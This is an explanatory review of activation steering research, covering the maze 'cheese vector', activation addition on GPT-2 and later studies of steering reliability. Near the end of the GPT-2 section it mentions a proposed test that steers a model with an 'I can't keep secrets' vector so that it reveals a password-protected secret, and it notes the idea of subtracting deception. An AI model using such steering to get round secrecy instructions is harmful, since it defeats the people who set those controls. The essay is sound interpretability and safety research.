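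The straight-line distance to the cheese is the weakest of the three features. Turner reported that it did not help in some regressions on the second set of mazes. Mini and colleagues fitted the three features to the 13 networks with *n* = 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficient for straight-line distance was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one, while the other two coefficients were negative in all 13.

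The regression supports the claim that context matters, since it makes nearly two-fifths fewer errors than the constant guess. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the mouse's moves are random and each maze had only one run. But the regression can't show that context selects between separate goals inside the network, because a single goal that depends on several distances could produce the same pattern.

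### A utility function instead of shards

A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and an agent with a fixed utility function chooses the action with the highest expected value. The simplest such function for this mouse gives the cheese one fixed value and the corner another, and discounts each by the number of steps needed to reach it.

With the discount factor from training, this version fails badly. Twenty extra steps reduce a value by only 2 per cent (0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98), so the mouse would make the same choice in nearly every maze unless the cheese and the corner were worth almost exactly the same. A steeper discount would make steps matter more, but straight-line distance still wouldn't matter. The evidence that straight-line distance does matter is therefore important to the case against simple utility functions, but it's the weakest part of the regression.

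The team suggested a better version themselves. In it, the mouse gains some value on every turn, and gains more the closer it is to the corner. Reaching the cheese adds a fixed bonus, the mouse discounts the future, and it doesn't know that the cheese ends the game. Cheese near the corner would then be more attractive, because the mouse would give up little by fetching it. A single objective would therefore explain the strongest effect in the regression. The team doubted that this model would hold up in detail but said it deserved a fair test.

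They also suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze, which would be evidence against any fixed utility function. The arrows for a whole maze could settle this, since they show what the mouse would do from every square. Data from decision squares can't, because they include only one choice per maze.

One critic thought the network was too weak to be good evidence about smarter agents, and predicted that the utility-based view would do better as agents improved. The critic offered even odds that DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that learns a model of its environment, would find the cheese in more than 90 per cent of test mazes after the same training. Turner said that such a result would be somewhat surprising. He also pointed out that a network with a quarter as many channels per layer had mastered the training task, and that even the *n* = 15 network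 sometimes went to the corner. Nobody had run the experiment by the end of the exchange.

Turner also thought that a deep convolutional network was very unlikely to learn an explicit path-finding algorithm without considerable changes to its architecture. One convolutional network with such a change plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. It is recurrent, meaning that it carries information from one step to the next. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that it builds plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet.

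A utility function could predict the choices of Taufeeque and colleagues' network well and still misdescribe how it makes them. The network loses 0.1 reward per move and generally takes shorter routes, as a utility function with a penalty per step would predict. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activations that represent its plans don't encode path length as a penalty. The network tends to choose a short route because the route's two halves connect before those of longer routes.

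Nobody appears to have fitted a utility model and a shard-like model of the maze network to the same mazes and compared their predictions. The regression shows which distances matter, but not which model better explains why. A fair comparison would give both models the same number of adjustable parameters and test them on the mouse's moves from every square of new mazes.

### Belief or motivation

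A reader challenged the word "goal" most directly, asking why the team described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation. The reader argued that moving the cheese should change the network's belief about where the cheese is, rather than its motivation, and that channel 55 changes in just that way. Before the results came out, a respondent to the team's questionnaire, *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, had drawn the same distinction. The respondent put about 12 per cent on being able to change what the mouse was trying to do without harming its navigation, and specified that merely editing where it perceives the cheese would not count.

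Grietzer replied that several channels encode the cheese's position, and that each seems to start a computation that encourages the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. He described the channels as perceptual gates to these computations. Turner replied that a motivation must consist of parts that aren't motivations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant a circuit that attracts the mouse to a target, where the target follows the cheese when there is any. On that definition, changing the network's representation of the cheese's position changes part of the motivation.

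The reader accepted that motivation reduces to simpler parts but worried that, in a sufficiently capable agent with complicated plans, no one could reliably work out which false belief would produce a desired kind of behaviour, such as putting red balls in a blue basket. The reader thought editing the agent's values might give more dependable control, if a separate part of the agent holds them. Turner agreed that retargeting of this kind wouldn't be very practical for artificial general intelligence. He was more interested in learning from the circuits how training forms goals.

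The findings best fit the reader's account of the edit. Subtracting the vector mostly hides the cheese at one position, and the mouse responds to an artificial signal much as it does to real cheese. The edits change which locations the network weighs, but it seems to weigh them in the same way.

Turner's definition is consistent with all of this, but it's too broad to settle whether the edit changes a goal or a perception. An early channel that responded only to yellow pixels could also be part of a circuit that attracts the mouse to cheese. Under the definition, switching that channel off would count as changing the motivation, even if the effect were the same as deleting the cheese from the picture.

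Grietzer's account predicts, more specifically, that the channels should have different effects. The more localised effect of channel 42 is some evidence for this. Mini also used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each activation contributes to an output, and found signs that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. But the team never worked out when each channel matters. Even if Grietzer is right, a gate only lets information through to the computation that pursues the cheese. The vector would be closing the gates, which fits the reader's view of what the edit changes.

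An older experiment described its edits in terms of perception from the start. *Understanding RL Vision*, published in 2020 by Jacob Hilton and colleagues, studied an agent that plays CoinRun, another Procgen game. Hilton's team edited the network's weights to "blind" the agent to certain hazards without otherwise changing its behaviour. They say they made these edits by hand, using their earlier analysis of the network, but Mini and colleagues say that Hilton's team found them by optimization.

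Hilton and colleagues checked the edits by looking at which hazards then made the agent fail. This confirms that the edits were specific, but it doesn't by itself confirm that the agent was blind to the hazards, because an agent that still detected them but no longer avoided them would fail in the same way. Similarly, an agent that ignores cheese may be failing to detect it or may no longer be seeking it.

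The CoinRun edits have a practical advantage because they change weights and so can apply wherever a hazard appears, while a cheese vector covers only one position. Turner initially gave a 70 per cent chance that vector edits would work at least as well as the CoinRun edit for buzzsaws. He lowered this to 40 per cent when he realised that a buzzsaw moves around the agent's field of view, then raised it to 60 per cent after further results.

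### Separating the two

A clearer test would look for an edit that stops the mouse from pursuing the cheese but leaves the cheese's location readable from the network's activations. The experimenter could train a probe on unedited runs to read the location from a layer after the edited one, then apply the edit and check whether the probe still gives the right location and whether the mouse still goes there. If the mouse stops pursuing the cheese and the probe also fails, the edit has probably hidden the cheese from the network. If the mouse stops but the probe still works, the edit has changed something closer to a goal.

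The cheese vector fails this test wherever the subtraction is exact, because every later layer then computes from the activations of a maze without cheese, so no probe could recover the cheese's location. The test would be more informative when the mouse is close to the cheese, because some trace of the location may remain there.

Two studies suggest that the unedited network can detect cheese without pursuing it, which is what passing the test might look like. Aristizabal's probes could still detect cheese that was too far away to have much influence. Trim and Grayston describe mazes where the mouse heads elsewhere even though the cheese shows up on a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that influence the output. Their maps are only a few hand-picked examples.

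An edit intended to change the network's goal would probably have to act in later layers, where the network weighs the cheese against the corner. Betley's edit to channel 121 is close to this kind of edit, since it couldn't have changed how earlier layers represent the cheese's location. But it mainly removed a tendency to go up, which was usually a mistake in the mazes he used. A change to the goal should affect movement in whichever direction leads to the cheese.

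A vector could also be computed from two mazes with the cheese in the same place, where the mouse pursues it in one and ignores it in the other. The cheese's location would largely cancel out of the difference. However, the mazes would have to differ in some other way, such as the length of the path to the cheese, so the vector might change what path the network detects. The top-right vector has the same problem.

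An edit that changes the goal should also keep working when the experimenter moves the cheese, and it should change how far the mouse will travel to reach the cheese. One could test this by fitting the regression again with the edit in place. If the mouse gives up at different distances than it did without the edit, wherever the cheese is in the maze, the edit has changed how much the cheese counts.

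### Plans and goals in other agents

The distinction is clearer in Sokoban agents, because experimenters can edit their plans without changing the objects on the board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues made an agent take the longer of two routes. They added a vector that means "the agent will never step here" on the short route and, at the start of the long route, one for the direction that leads along it. In 200 levels with two ways of walking to the boxes, the agent solved 90 to 99 per cent by the long route, depending on the layer. With vectors from untrained probes, the figure was about 30 per cent.

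The edit counted as a success only if the agent still put every box on a target, so a successful edit changed the route but not the final goal. The edit may still work partly through perception. In the similar network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied, obstacles produce negative activations that cut off a planned path, so a vector meaning "never step here" might have much the same effect as an imaginary wall.

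Taufeeque and colleagues went further in separating the two kinds of information, labelling 59 channels that represent planned paths and eight that mainly represent the locations of targets, boxes or the agent. When they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the agent solved 57.6 per cent fewer levels. When they did the same to the 37 other channels, which include the eight for locations, it solved 10.5 per cent fewer. The agent can still see the locations in each new picture, so this measures which channels store plans over time, not whether the agent needs to know where things are. The maze network has no memory, and nobody has found a comparable set of plan channels in it.

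Changing an agent's beliefs alone can greatly change its behaviour. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) studies agents that keep a mistaken belief about their environment after observing evidence against it. When the experimenters corrected the belief by hand, the agents succeeded much more often at the same task. So the size of the cheese vector's effect is weak evidence about whether the vector changes a goal.

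Behaviour is also hard to interpret without an edit. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate a small grid that contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. It might have believed that it needed the key, or the key might have attracted it even without that belief. To help with such questions, they used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid and compared its moves with both that map and the real one. The moves were broadly consistent with the internal map, so some apparent failures to pursue the goal may be reasonable moves based on a wrong map.

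*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical about finding goals inside networks at all. It reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks. Classifiers that received only a network's weights couldn't identify which task it had learned, according to the paper because very different weights can implement the same goal. This is a good reason not to expect channel 55 to track cheese in another network, but it doesn't rule out finding a goal within one network by editing its activations and observing what changes.

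The closest example of editing a goal and a belief separately comes from a language model that writes code. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave the model a list of small tasks to program in order. They found a set of attention heads (components that gather information from earlier text) that represent the next task. Like the cheese-tracking channels, these heads are redundant. The model could largely continue after 122 of them were disabled, but disabling 250 sharply reduced its performance.

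Sen Sharma and colleagues then made two edits. In one, they replaced what the heads read from the task list with information from another list, but left the record of finished work unchanged. The model programmed the other list's next task about 94 per cent of the time. In the other, they kept the list and replaced the signal that the heads use to look for unfinished tasks, to make the model behave as if it had already completed one more. It skipped ahead as predicted about 57 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent when they edited random heads.

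The first edit changes the model's goal, and the second changes its estimate of its progress. Sen Sharma and colleagues use three criteria for a goal: it must exist before the action, allow different means in different settings, and persist until the action is complete. The cheese-tracking channels arguably meet the second and third, because they can guide the mouse along different routes in different mazes and they signal the cheese's position at every step. But they also signal it when the mouse is about to walk past the cheese, so they don't represent a commitment to going there.

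Even the edit to the task list partly changes the model's perception of its instructions, because the model gets its task by repeatedly reading the prompt and the edit replaces what it reads. Sen Sharma and colleagues note that their representation would not count as a goal if a goal must be a single state that the system maintains throughout. The maze network starts afresh from each picture, so by that standard it couldn't have a goal for an edit to change.

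## From the maze to GPT-2: activation addition

In March 2023 Turner published the algebraic value-editing conjecture, which holds that one can "deeply modify a range of alignment-relevant model properties" without retraining, using arithmetic as simple as the cheese vector's. His example is a niceness vector for a language model. An experimenter runs the model on one prompt that leads it to write something nice and another that doesn't, subtracts the second set of activations from the first, and adds the difference to the model's activations whenever it runs.

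Turner illustrates the idea with an imaginary "donut vector" for people. You would record someone's brain activity while they watch television and smell a donut, record it again without the smell, and subtract the second recording from the first. Adding the difference to their brain activity at work would make them want a donut. The person need not actively want the thing in either situation. Someone who never wants to be nice may still resist it less in one situation than in another, and adding a large multiple of that difference might make them want to be nice. Turner imagined subtracting deception from an AI system in much the same way. Using a large multiple assumes that the effect keeps growing with the coefficient, but in the one maze where he varied the coefficient, the top-right vector's effect stopped growing at about 1.

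Training stores what a network learns in its weights, so it isn't obvious why activations should contain a goal. Julian Schulz, who gave the team feedback, offered an explanation based on shard theory. If an agent has several goals and its current situation determines which one is active, then the activations, which hold information about that situation, must also reflect the active goal. Editing activations could therefore switch on a goal the network already has, but adding one it lacks would be difficult. Turner accepted that limit and didn't expect such edits to replace training.

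Turner estimated the probability that these edits could quickly remove or modify a language model's values. His estimate fell from 60 per cent to 35 and then rose to 65. He attributed the rise to further results and to related work he had learned about in the meantime. His estimate for agents that play Atari games fell from 50 per cent to 30 and then rose to 80. The larger rise makes sense, because a second maze vector is better evidence about other game-playing networks than about language models.

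When Turner repeated the language-model estimate in his post on the top-right vector, he replaced "values" with "decision-making influences", which is an easier standard to meet. He also wrote that readers now had the evidence behind the 65 per cent, which suggests that he settled on that figure before seeing any results from a language model. The team had made a first attempt on GPT-2 by the time the post came out, and he asked readers to guess whether the team would claim vectors for truth-telling, love, accepting death and speaking French. The team later published examples for love and something close to accepting death, but not for truth-telling, and an hour's search for a French vector failed.

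### From January to October 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Turner tries the first cheese vector |
| March 2023 | The team publishes its posts on the maze network |
| 13 May 2023 | The team publishes a post on steering GPT-2-XL |
| August 2023 | The first version of the activation addition paper appears |
| October 2023 | Mini and colleagues publish the maze paper |

The exact date in May comes from *Activation Engineering*, a LessWrong page that collects posts on the subject. The maze experiment came first and led to the language-model method, but its formal paper appeared two months after the method's.

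### Two prompts and a coefficient

GPT-2-XL, the largest version of the GPT-2 language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a list of 1,600 numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads these lists and adds its output to them. Layers can carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, but not from later tokens to earlier ones. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into probabilities for the next token.

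The method that the team called activation addition, or ActAdd, works as follows:

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". If one has fewer tokens, pad it with spaces.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual streams just before a chosen layer.
3. Subtract the second recording from the first, position by position. The result is the steering vector.
4. Run the model on the text it is to continue. Just before the same layer, multiply the steering vector by a coefficient, add it to the residual streams at the start of the text, and let the remaining layers finish as usual.

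Let R(p) stand for the residual streams before the chosen layer when the model reads prompt p, and let p₊ and p₋ be the contrasting prompts. The edited streams are

R′(p) = R(p) + c · [R(p₊) − R(p₋)]

where c is the coefficient. The addition applies only to the positions that the steering vector covers.

In one of the team's examples, the "Love" − "Hate" vector was added at layer 6 with a coefficient of 5, and the prompt was "I hate you because". Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued with "you're a coward". With the vector, it continued with "you're a wonderful person" and then wrote about wanting to be together.

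GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so the vector covers two positions, which line up with "I" and "hate" in the prompt "I hate you because". Every text also starts with a marker, but its residual stream is the same for both prompts used to compute the vector, so it cancels in the subtraction. The edit does not change the layer 6 activations for "you" and "because", but later layers carry its effect to them.

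This example is therefore weaker evidence, because a large vector added to the word "hate" might partly erase it. Adding random numbers of the same size to this prompt would test that, but the team demonstrated its random-number control on another prompt. The example is also the most striking of three attempts. The team chose the pair that opens the post from 30 attempts because it wanted a clear change of sentiment without profanity.

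Without the subtraction, adding the "Love" activations with a coefficient of 10 didn't produce loving text. Any prompt's activations contain a lot of information unrelated to its meaning, such as the fact that a text has just begun, and subtracting a second prompt's activations removes much of what the two share. Even subtracting the activations for a space helped.

Other failures are harder to explain. "Anger" − "Calm" made the model's output angry, but the same words in lower case, with a space before "anger", had little effect, and the team found that a smaller vector was not the reason. "Anger" − "Calm" still produced coherent text with a coefficient of 2,000, whereas a wedding vector made the output incoherent at 100. The model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, which explains why text can stay coherent with a very large coefficient, but not why the wedding vector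 did more damage at 100 than the anger vector did at 2,000. The team also tried to give the model a conditional instruction, to follow the word "goose" with a particular phrase, but the model produced gibberish.

### Whether the model just reads an extra word

The dispute over whether the cheese vector changes a goal or a perception has a counterpart in GPT-2. A wedding vector might simply act as an indirect prompt, making GPT-2 process the text as if it began with the word "weddings".

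To test this, the team had GPT-4 write essays about the wedding and shipping industries, then measured GPT-2-XL's perplexity on each sentence. Perplexity is lower when the model predicts the text better. The table gives perplexity with each change divided by perplexity without it.

| | Sentences about weddings | Sentences about shipping |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the "weddings" vector at layer 16 | 0.875 | 0.994 |
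| Typing "weddings" before the sentence | 0.890 | 1.132 |

Both changes made wedding sentences easier to predict. The typed word also made shipping sentences noticeably harder to predict, but the vector didn't, so the two aren't equivalent. This doesn't show that steering beats prompting, as the team acknowledges, because someone who wanted text about weddings would ask for it instead of just typing the word in front.

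In another test, the team took the "Anger" − "Calm" difference from the very start of the model, where the residual stream represents little beyond the words themselves, and added it before layer 20. This did not make the output angrier. A difference taken before layer 2 sometimes worked, but less well than the usual vector, even after the team scaled it up to the same size. The layers between these early points and layer 20 must therefore contribute much of what makes the vector work.

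But some information about the exact words survives. A vector from the prompt "I talk about weddings constantly", added before layer 20, led the model to write "talk about weddings" almost word for word. The team also added a wedding vector at the end of the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". The most probable next tokens included "party", "ceremony" and "dress", which make no sense after "said", but a reader pointed out that they are natural continuations of "wedding". So the vector does act rather like an inserted word at the positions it directly changes. When the team added the vector near the start or in the middle of the prompt, the text stayed coherent and still mentioned weddings more.

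The choice of layer and coefficient also matters. Adding the "weddings" vector before layer 9 made shipping sentences harder to predict, while adding it at layers 10 to 17 gave the benefit without this side effect. At layer 16, coefficients above 3 began to harm the model. Several of the team's showcase examples used larger coefficients, and the team concedes that some of these probably degraded the model.

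### Sentiment, toxicity and factual knowledge

The latest version of the activation addition paper adds tests on two newer Meta models, OPT and Llama 3. In the sentiment test, a model had to continue a negative text positively or a positive text negatively. A classifier checked whether it succeeded, and another language model scored how unnatural the writing was (the "disfluency" columns, where lower is better). FUDGE and PREADD are earlier methods for controlling a model's output.

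| Method | Negative to positive: success | Disfluency | Positive to negative: success | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.445 | 9.38 | 0.175 | 8.95 |
| OPT, prompted | 0.365 | 50.9 | 0.307 | 53.5 |
| OPT, ActAdd | 0.564 | 20.95 | 0.432 | 24.2 |
| FUDGE | 0.551 | 22.7 | 0.532 | 25.1 |
| OPT, PREADD | 0.624 | 67.1 | 0.631 | 68.4 |
| Llama 3, unsteered | 0.417 | 6.09 | 0.138 | 5.8 |
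| Llama 3, ActAdd | 0.669 | 15.2 | 0.268 | 8.6 |

ActAdd works, since it raised the success rate on both models in both directions. The team claims a state-of-the-art result for turning negative text positive, based on the 0.669 for Llama 3. On OPT, the model on which both ActAdd and PREADD were tested, ActAdd did worse in both directions, though its text was much more fluent. In the positive-to-negative direction, FUDGE beat ActAdd on both models.

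Even the advantage in fluency is uncertain. The figures for the rival methods come from other researchers, who sampled from all possible next tokens. The ActAdd team sampled only from the most probable ones, which tends to produce smoother text. Steering also raised disfluency to between 1.5 and 3 times the unsteered level and made Llama 3's positive continuations less relevant to the text they continued. Their relevance score, which measures similarity in meaning, fell from 0.426 to 0.275.

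The team also reports a state-of-the-art reduction in toxic output, as scored by Perspective, an automated service that rates toxicity. The same difference in sampling settings applies to this result.

The team tested for side effects on general knowledge with factual questions from the ConceptNet benchmark. It ran the model with and without a wedding vector and measured how often the right answer was among the most probable tokens. The vector made a negligible difference, no matter how many of the top tokens the team counted. This is good evidence that one topic vector can leave knowledge of unrelated facts intact, but weaker evidence about the method as a whole, because a vector for anger or love at a high coefficient might do more damage. The team hadn't examined the effect on reasoning.

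### Comparing the two methods

Both methods need only one pair of inputs, require no training, and edit a layer well inside the network. In other respects, they differ more than their shared arithmetic suggests.

| | Cheese vector | ActAdd on GPT-2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of inputs | One maze with and without cheese | Two short prompts |
| What the difference isolates | An object at one place | A topic or tone |
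| Where the experimenter applies it | Mostly the same maze | Unrelated prompts |
| Typical coefficient | −1 | 1 to 15 |
| Random numbers of similar size | Navigation falls apart | Text stays coherent |
| Network | Convolutional | Transformer |

The maze pair is a cleaner comparison because its two pictures differ only in the cheese, whereas "Love" and "Hate" also differ in spelling, number of tokens and the phrases they usually appear in. This problem had already appeared in work on image generators. In 2016 Tom White computed a "smile vector" by subtracting the average internal representation of unsmiling faces from that of smiling ones. Women smiled more often than men in the photographs, so the vector also made faces look less masculine until White balanced the two groups.

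On the other hand, the GPT-2 result owes less to cancellation. Far from the cheese, subtracting the cheese vector often gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. The same thing happens with ActAdd only if the prompt is p₋ itself and the coefficient is 1:

R(p₋) + [R(p₊) − R(p₋)] = R(p₊)

Adding "Love" − "Hate" to the prompt "Hate" with a coefficient of 1 therefore gives the activations for "Love". But the team's examples use other prompts, mostly with larger coefficients, so the terms don't cancel. "Anger" − "Calm" is about as large as the model's normal activations before the team multiplies it by 10. The team roughly estimates that the vector then makes up about ten elevenths of the input to later layers at those positions. The model still writes sensible sentences, which is more surprising than most of the maze results.

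GPT-2-XL's tolerance of random numbers may explain part of this. Adding random numbers the size of the "Anger" − "Calm" vector hardly changed its text, and the text was still coherent when they were ten times as large. One reason could be that the edit changes only the first few tokens, so the model can still use the rest. In the maze, the random numbers may have covered the whole layer. This tolerance makes damage a less likely explanation for the steering, as does the fact that the anger vector made the text angry while changing the next-token probabilities less than random numbers did.

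The vectors also differ in where they can be used. A cheese vector works in another maze only if the cheese is in nearly the same place, while the team used its GPT-2 vectors on prompts unrelated to the ones they came from. The cheese vector removes one object from one place, while the language-model vectors seem closer to a general tendency, which the team first thought it had found in the maze. The choice of layer also seems to matter less in GPT-2-XL, which responded well across a range of layers, whereas Turner recalled good results at only one layer of the maze network.

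The cheese vector is subtracted and ActAdd's vectors are added, but this is partly a difference in notation, since subtracting "cheese minus no cheese" is the same as adding "no cheese minus cheese". It matters more whether a vector works in both directions. Like the top-right vector, the wedding vector didn't. Adding it made wedding text more probable up to a point, but subtracting it didn't have the opposite effect. The explanation from the maze may apply here too, since a text can't mention weddings less than not at all. A text can express either love or hate, so one would expect a vector built from that pair to work in both directions.

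The difference in architecture could also matter. Turner was puzzled that the arithmetic worked in the maze network, partly because it has no residual stream running from beginning to end. In a transformer, every layer adds to the same lists of numbers (the residual stream), so it's easier to see why the network might still work after one more addition.

These results don't establish the "deeply" part of the conjecture. Changing the topic or tone of GPT-2's text is very different from changing how a model behaves when it could gain by lying, and the team acknowledged that its method might produce only "cute but relatively unimportant" changes in style. Tristan Hume suggested a harder test, in which researchers would tell a capable model to keep a secret unless someone gives a password, then find an "I can't keep secrets" vector that makes it reveal the secret. Turner gave a 65 per cent chance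 that a competent team could do this within eight months.

### Earlier work and the question of credit

Researchers were adding vectors to networks' internal representations before 2023. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues showed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". White's smile vector is a closer precedent, because it is a difference between two sets of representations that changes a network's output without retraining. However, White averaged over many labelled images, while the cheese vector requires only two.

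For language models, the main predecessor is a 2022 paper by Nishant Subramani and colleagues, from which Mini and colleagues take the term "steering vector". Subramani's team froze a small version of GPT-2 and used gradient descent, the usual training procedure, to search for a vector that made the model produce a chosen sentence. They could also change the sentiment of sentences by adding and subtracting such vectors. Mini's team found their vector by subtracting activations, without a search, which makes experiments much faster. Their method also reveals more about the network, because an optimiser might find a vector that works for reasons unrelated to how the network normally represents things.

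The "truth vector" work that inspired the cheese vector was probably a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, who looked for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. A post on finding causal directions in language models' activations appeared on LessWrong on 14 December 2022, a month before the cheese vector.

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues had meanwhile developed task arithmetic, which applies the same idea to weights. They subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning on a task from its weights afterwards, then added the difference to strengthen the model's skill at that task or subtracted it to weaken the skill. This changes the model permanently and requires fine-tuning for each task.

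Inference-time intervention, by Kenneth Li and colleagues, appeared in June 2023, between the GPT-2 post and the activation addition paper. It shifts a language model's activations during a run to make its answers more truthful. Unlike ActAdd, it uses a set of labelled answers to work out where and in what direction to shift them. The two methods appeared so close together that they look like independent work, and the ActAdd team calls Li's paper contemporaneous.

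In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its language model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one of its internal features. In response, Turner claimed credit for predicting how important such techniques would become, and called this his most successful prediction ever. He wrote that the maze and GPT-2 papers were "under-cited/-credited" and asked people to cite them.

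The record partly supports this. The cheese vector led directly to activation addition. Turner, Mini and MacDiarmid worked on both, the arithmetic is the same, and the GPT-2 post presents the maze result as its predecessor. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues including Turner, extends the method by averaging the difference over many pairs of examples. The forecast was also public two months before the GPT-2 results, although the only evidence that the first 60 per cent figure dates from January is Turner's own log.

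Other parts of the claim go too far. Turner wrote in 2024 that he had made the prediction well before anyone tried steering vectors on large language models. Subramani's team had tried them on GPT-2 in 2022, unless one considers their version too small to count. In the GPT-2 post, Turner's team said they weren't the first to steer a language model by adding vectors, and claimed only to be the first to do it without optimisation. Mini and colleagues claim even less. They cite Subramani's, Li's and the team's own language-model work as examples of activation engineering, and present the maze experiment as showing that the same techniques can steer a reinforcement learning policy.

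That framing and the October publication date may help explain why later researchers overlooked the maze paper, since it reads like an extension of the language-model work. Golden Gate Claude also fits Turner's complaint only loosely. Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature they had found by training a sparse autoencoder, instead of adding a difference between two inputs. The closest equivalent in the maze project is the edit to a single activation in channel 55.

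## How difference vectors have fared in larger models

In 2024 Turner added a note to the cheese vector post, writing that the algebraic value-editing conjecture "seems true". He cited the GPT-2 results and contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues had tried on Meta's Llama 2 chat model. Both show that adding a difference between activations can change what a language model writes. Later measurements support this finding, but they give less support to the idea that such edits change a model deeply or reliably. In most comparisons, a well-written prompt has worked better than these edits.

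### From one pair to an average

Most later experiments compute a vector by averaging over many examples instead of using a single pair of inputs, an approach researchers began using in 2023. A pair such as "Love" and "Hate" differs in more than meaning, and averaging should largely cancel the accidental differences.

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, explain why this works. They take a set of texts that share some target property and write the activations for the i-th text as

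xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

Here f is the direction that represents the property, and αᵢ is how strongly the text shows it. The offset b is the same for everything the model reads. The last term, vᵢ, covers whatever is peculiar to that text. The average over n texts is

mean(x) = mean(α) · f + b + mean(v)

If the peculiarities are independent and have no overall direction, their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 250 texts, their average is about a sixteenth of the size of a typical vᵢ. The offset doesn't shrink, so Jorgensen and colleagues remove it by subtracting the average activations for a sample of general text, a step they call mean-centring.

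The offset can hide the target almost completely. Jorgensen and colleagues found the words most closely associated with GPT-2-XL's vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. All three vectors gave the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous", until they were centred, when the words included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports. On six short tasks, such as naming a country's capital, centring raised the accuracy of steering the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent at one layer, though it didn't help at every layer.

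Contrastive activation addition averages over pairs. Each example has a question xᵢ, an answer yᵢ⁺ that shows the target behaviour and an answer yᵢ⁻ that doesn't. If a(x, y) stands for the activations at the answer, the steering vector for N examples is

s = (1/N) · Σ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)]

The subtraction removes the offset and much of the question's contribution, and the averaging reduces what is specific to each pair. But averaging can't remove an unrelated difference that every pair shares. If the answer showing the behaviour were always "Yes", the vector would partly represent "Yes", just as White's smile vector also represented gender.

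### How often a vector pushes the wrong way

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested the averaged method on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. For each behaviour, they computed a vector from 250 questions and measured how far it shifted the model's preference between the two answers on 500 others.

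The vectors worked on average, but for about a third of the questions they made the model less likely to give the intended answer. That share ranged from 3 per cent for one behaviour to 50 per cent for another. A shift in the wrong direction doesn't necessarily change the model's answer, so the share of answers that got worse may be smaller. In the maze, by comparison, subtracting the cheese vector noticeably raised the probability of the move toward the cheese in only one of the 100 seeds.

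Averaging over more examples probably wouldn't help. Braun and colleagues found that vectors computed from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles, so the peculiarities of individual examples had already cancelled out. The formula's weaker assumption is that a behaviour has a single direction f. Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. When the differences were scattered, their average poorly matched the difference for any particular question. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple an edit for many behaviours.

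A vector that steers well also may not be the model's own representation of the behaviour. Braun and colleagues worded the training prompts in seven ways. The resulting vectors steered about equally well, but the cosine similarity between two vectors for the same behaviour could be as low as 0.07.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures by what the activations look like before steering. In the most common type, which accounts for between 30 and 90 per cent of failures, the activations for the prompt point away from the steering vector. The paper takes this to mean that the model doesn't encode the concept for that prompt. The cheese vector from seed 0 perhaps failed in seed 3 for a similar reason, since there was no cheese at that position for the network to encode.

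### Prompts and fine-tuning as competitors

Prompting can also change a model's behavior. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering by vectors on 500 concepts, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model had to follow ordinary instructions while working a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its response. Another language model scored each response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

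| Method | Mean overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (three methods) | 0.615 to 0.741 |
| Vector learned by training (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Averaged difference | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

The harmonic mean is zero if any of the three scores is zero, and otherwise it lies between 1 and 2. The averaged vectors' average of 0.239 therefore means that only 12 to 24 per cent of their responses scored above zero on all three, compared with 45 to 89 per cent for prompting. The vectors did this badly even though Wu and colleagues chose the best strength separately for each concept.

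However, the same averaged vectors were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a direction can track a concept closely without giving good control over what the model writes.

AxBench is too narrow to test the conjecture fully. The conjecture is about properties that matter for alignment, but AxBench takes its concepts from automatically generated labels, which tend to be about particular words and phrases. The benchmark also measures only how well a method can add something, whereas the cheese vector succeeded at removing something.

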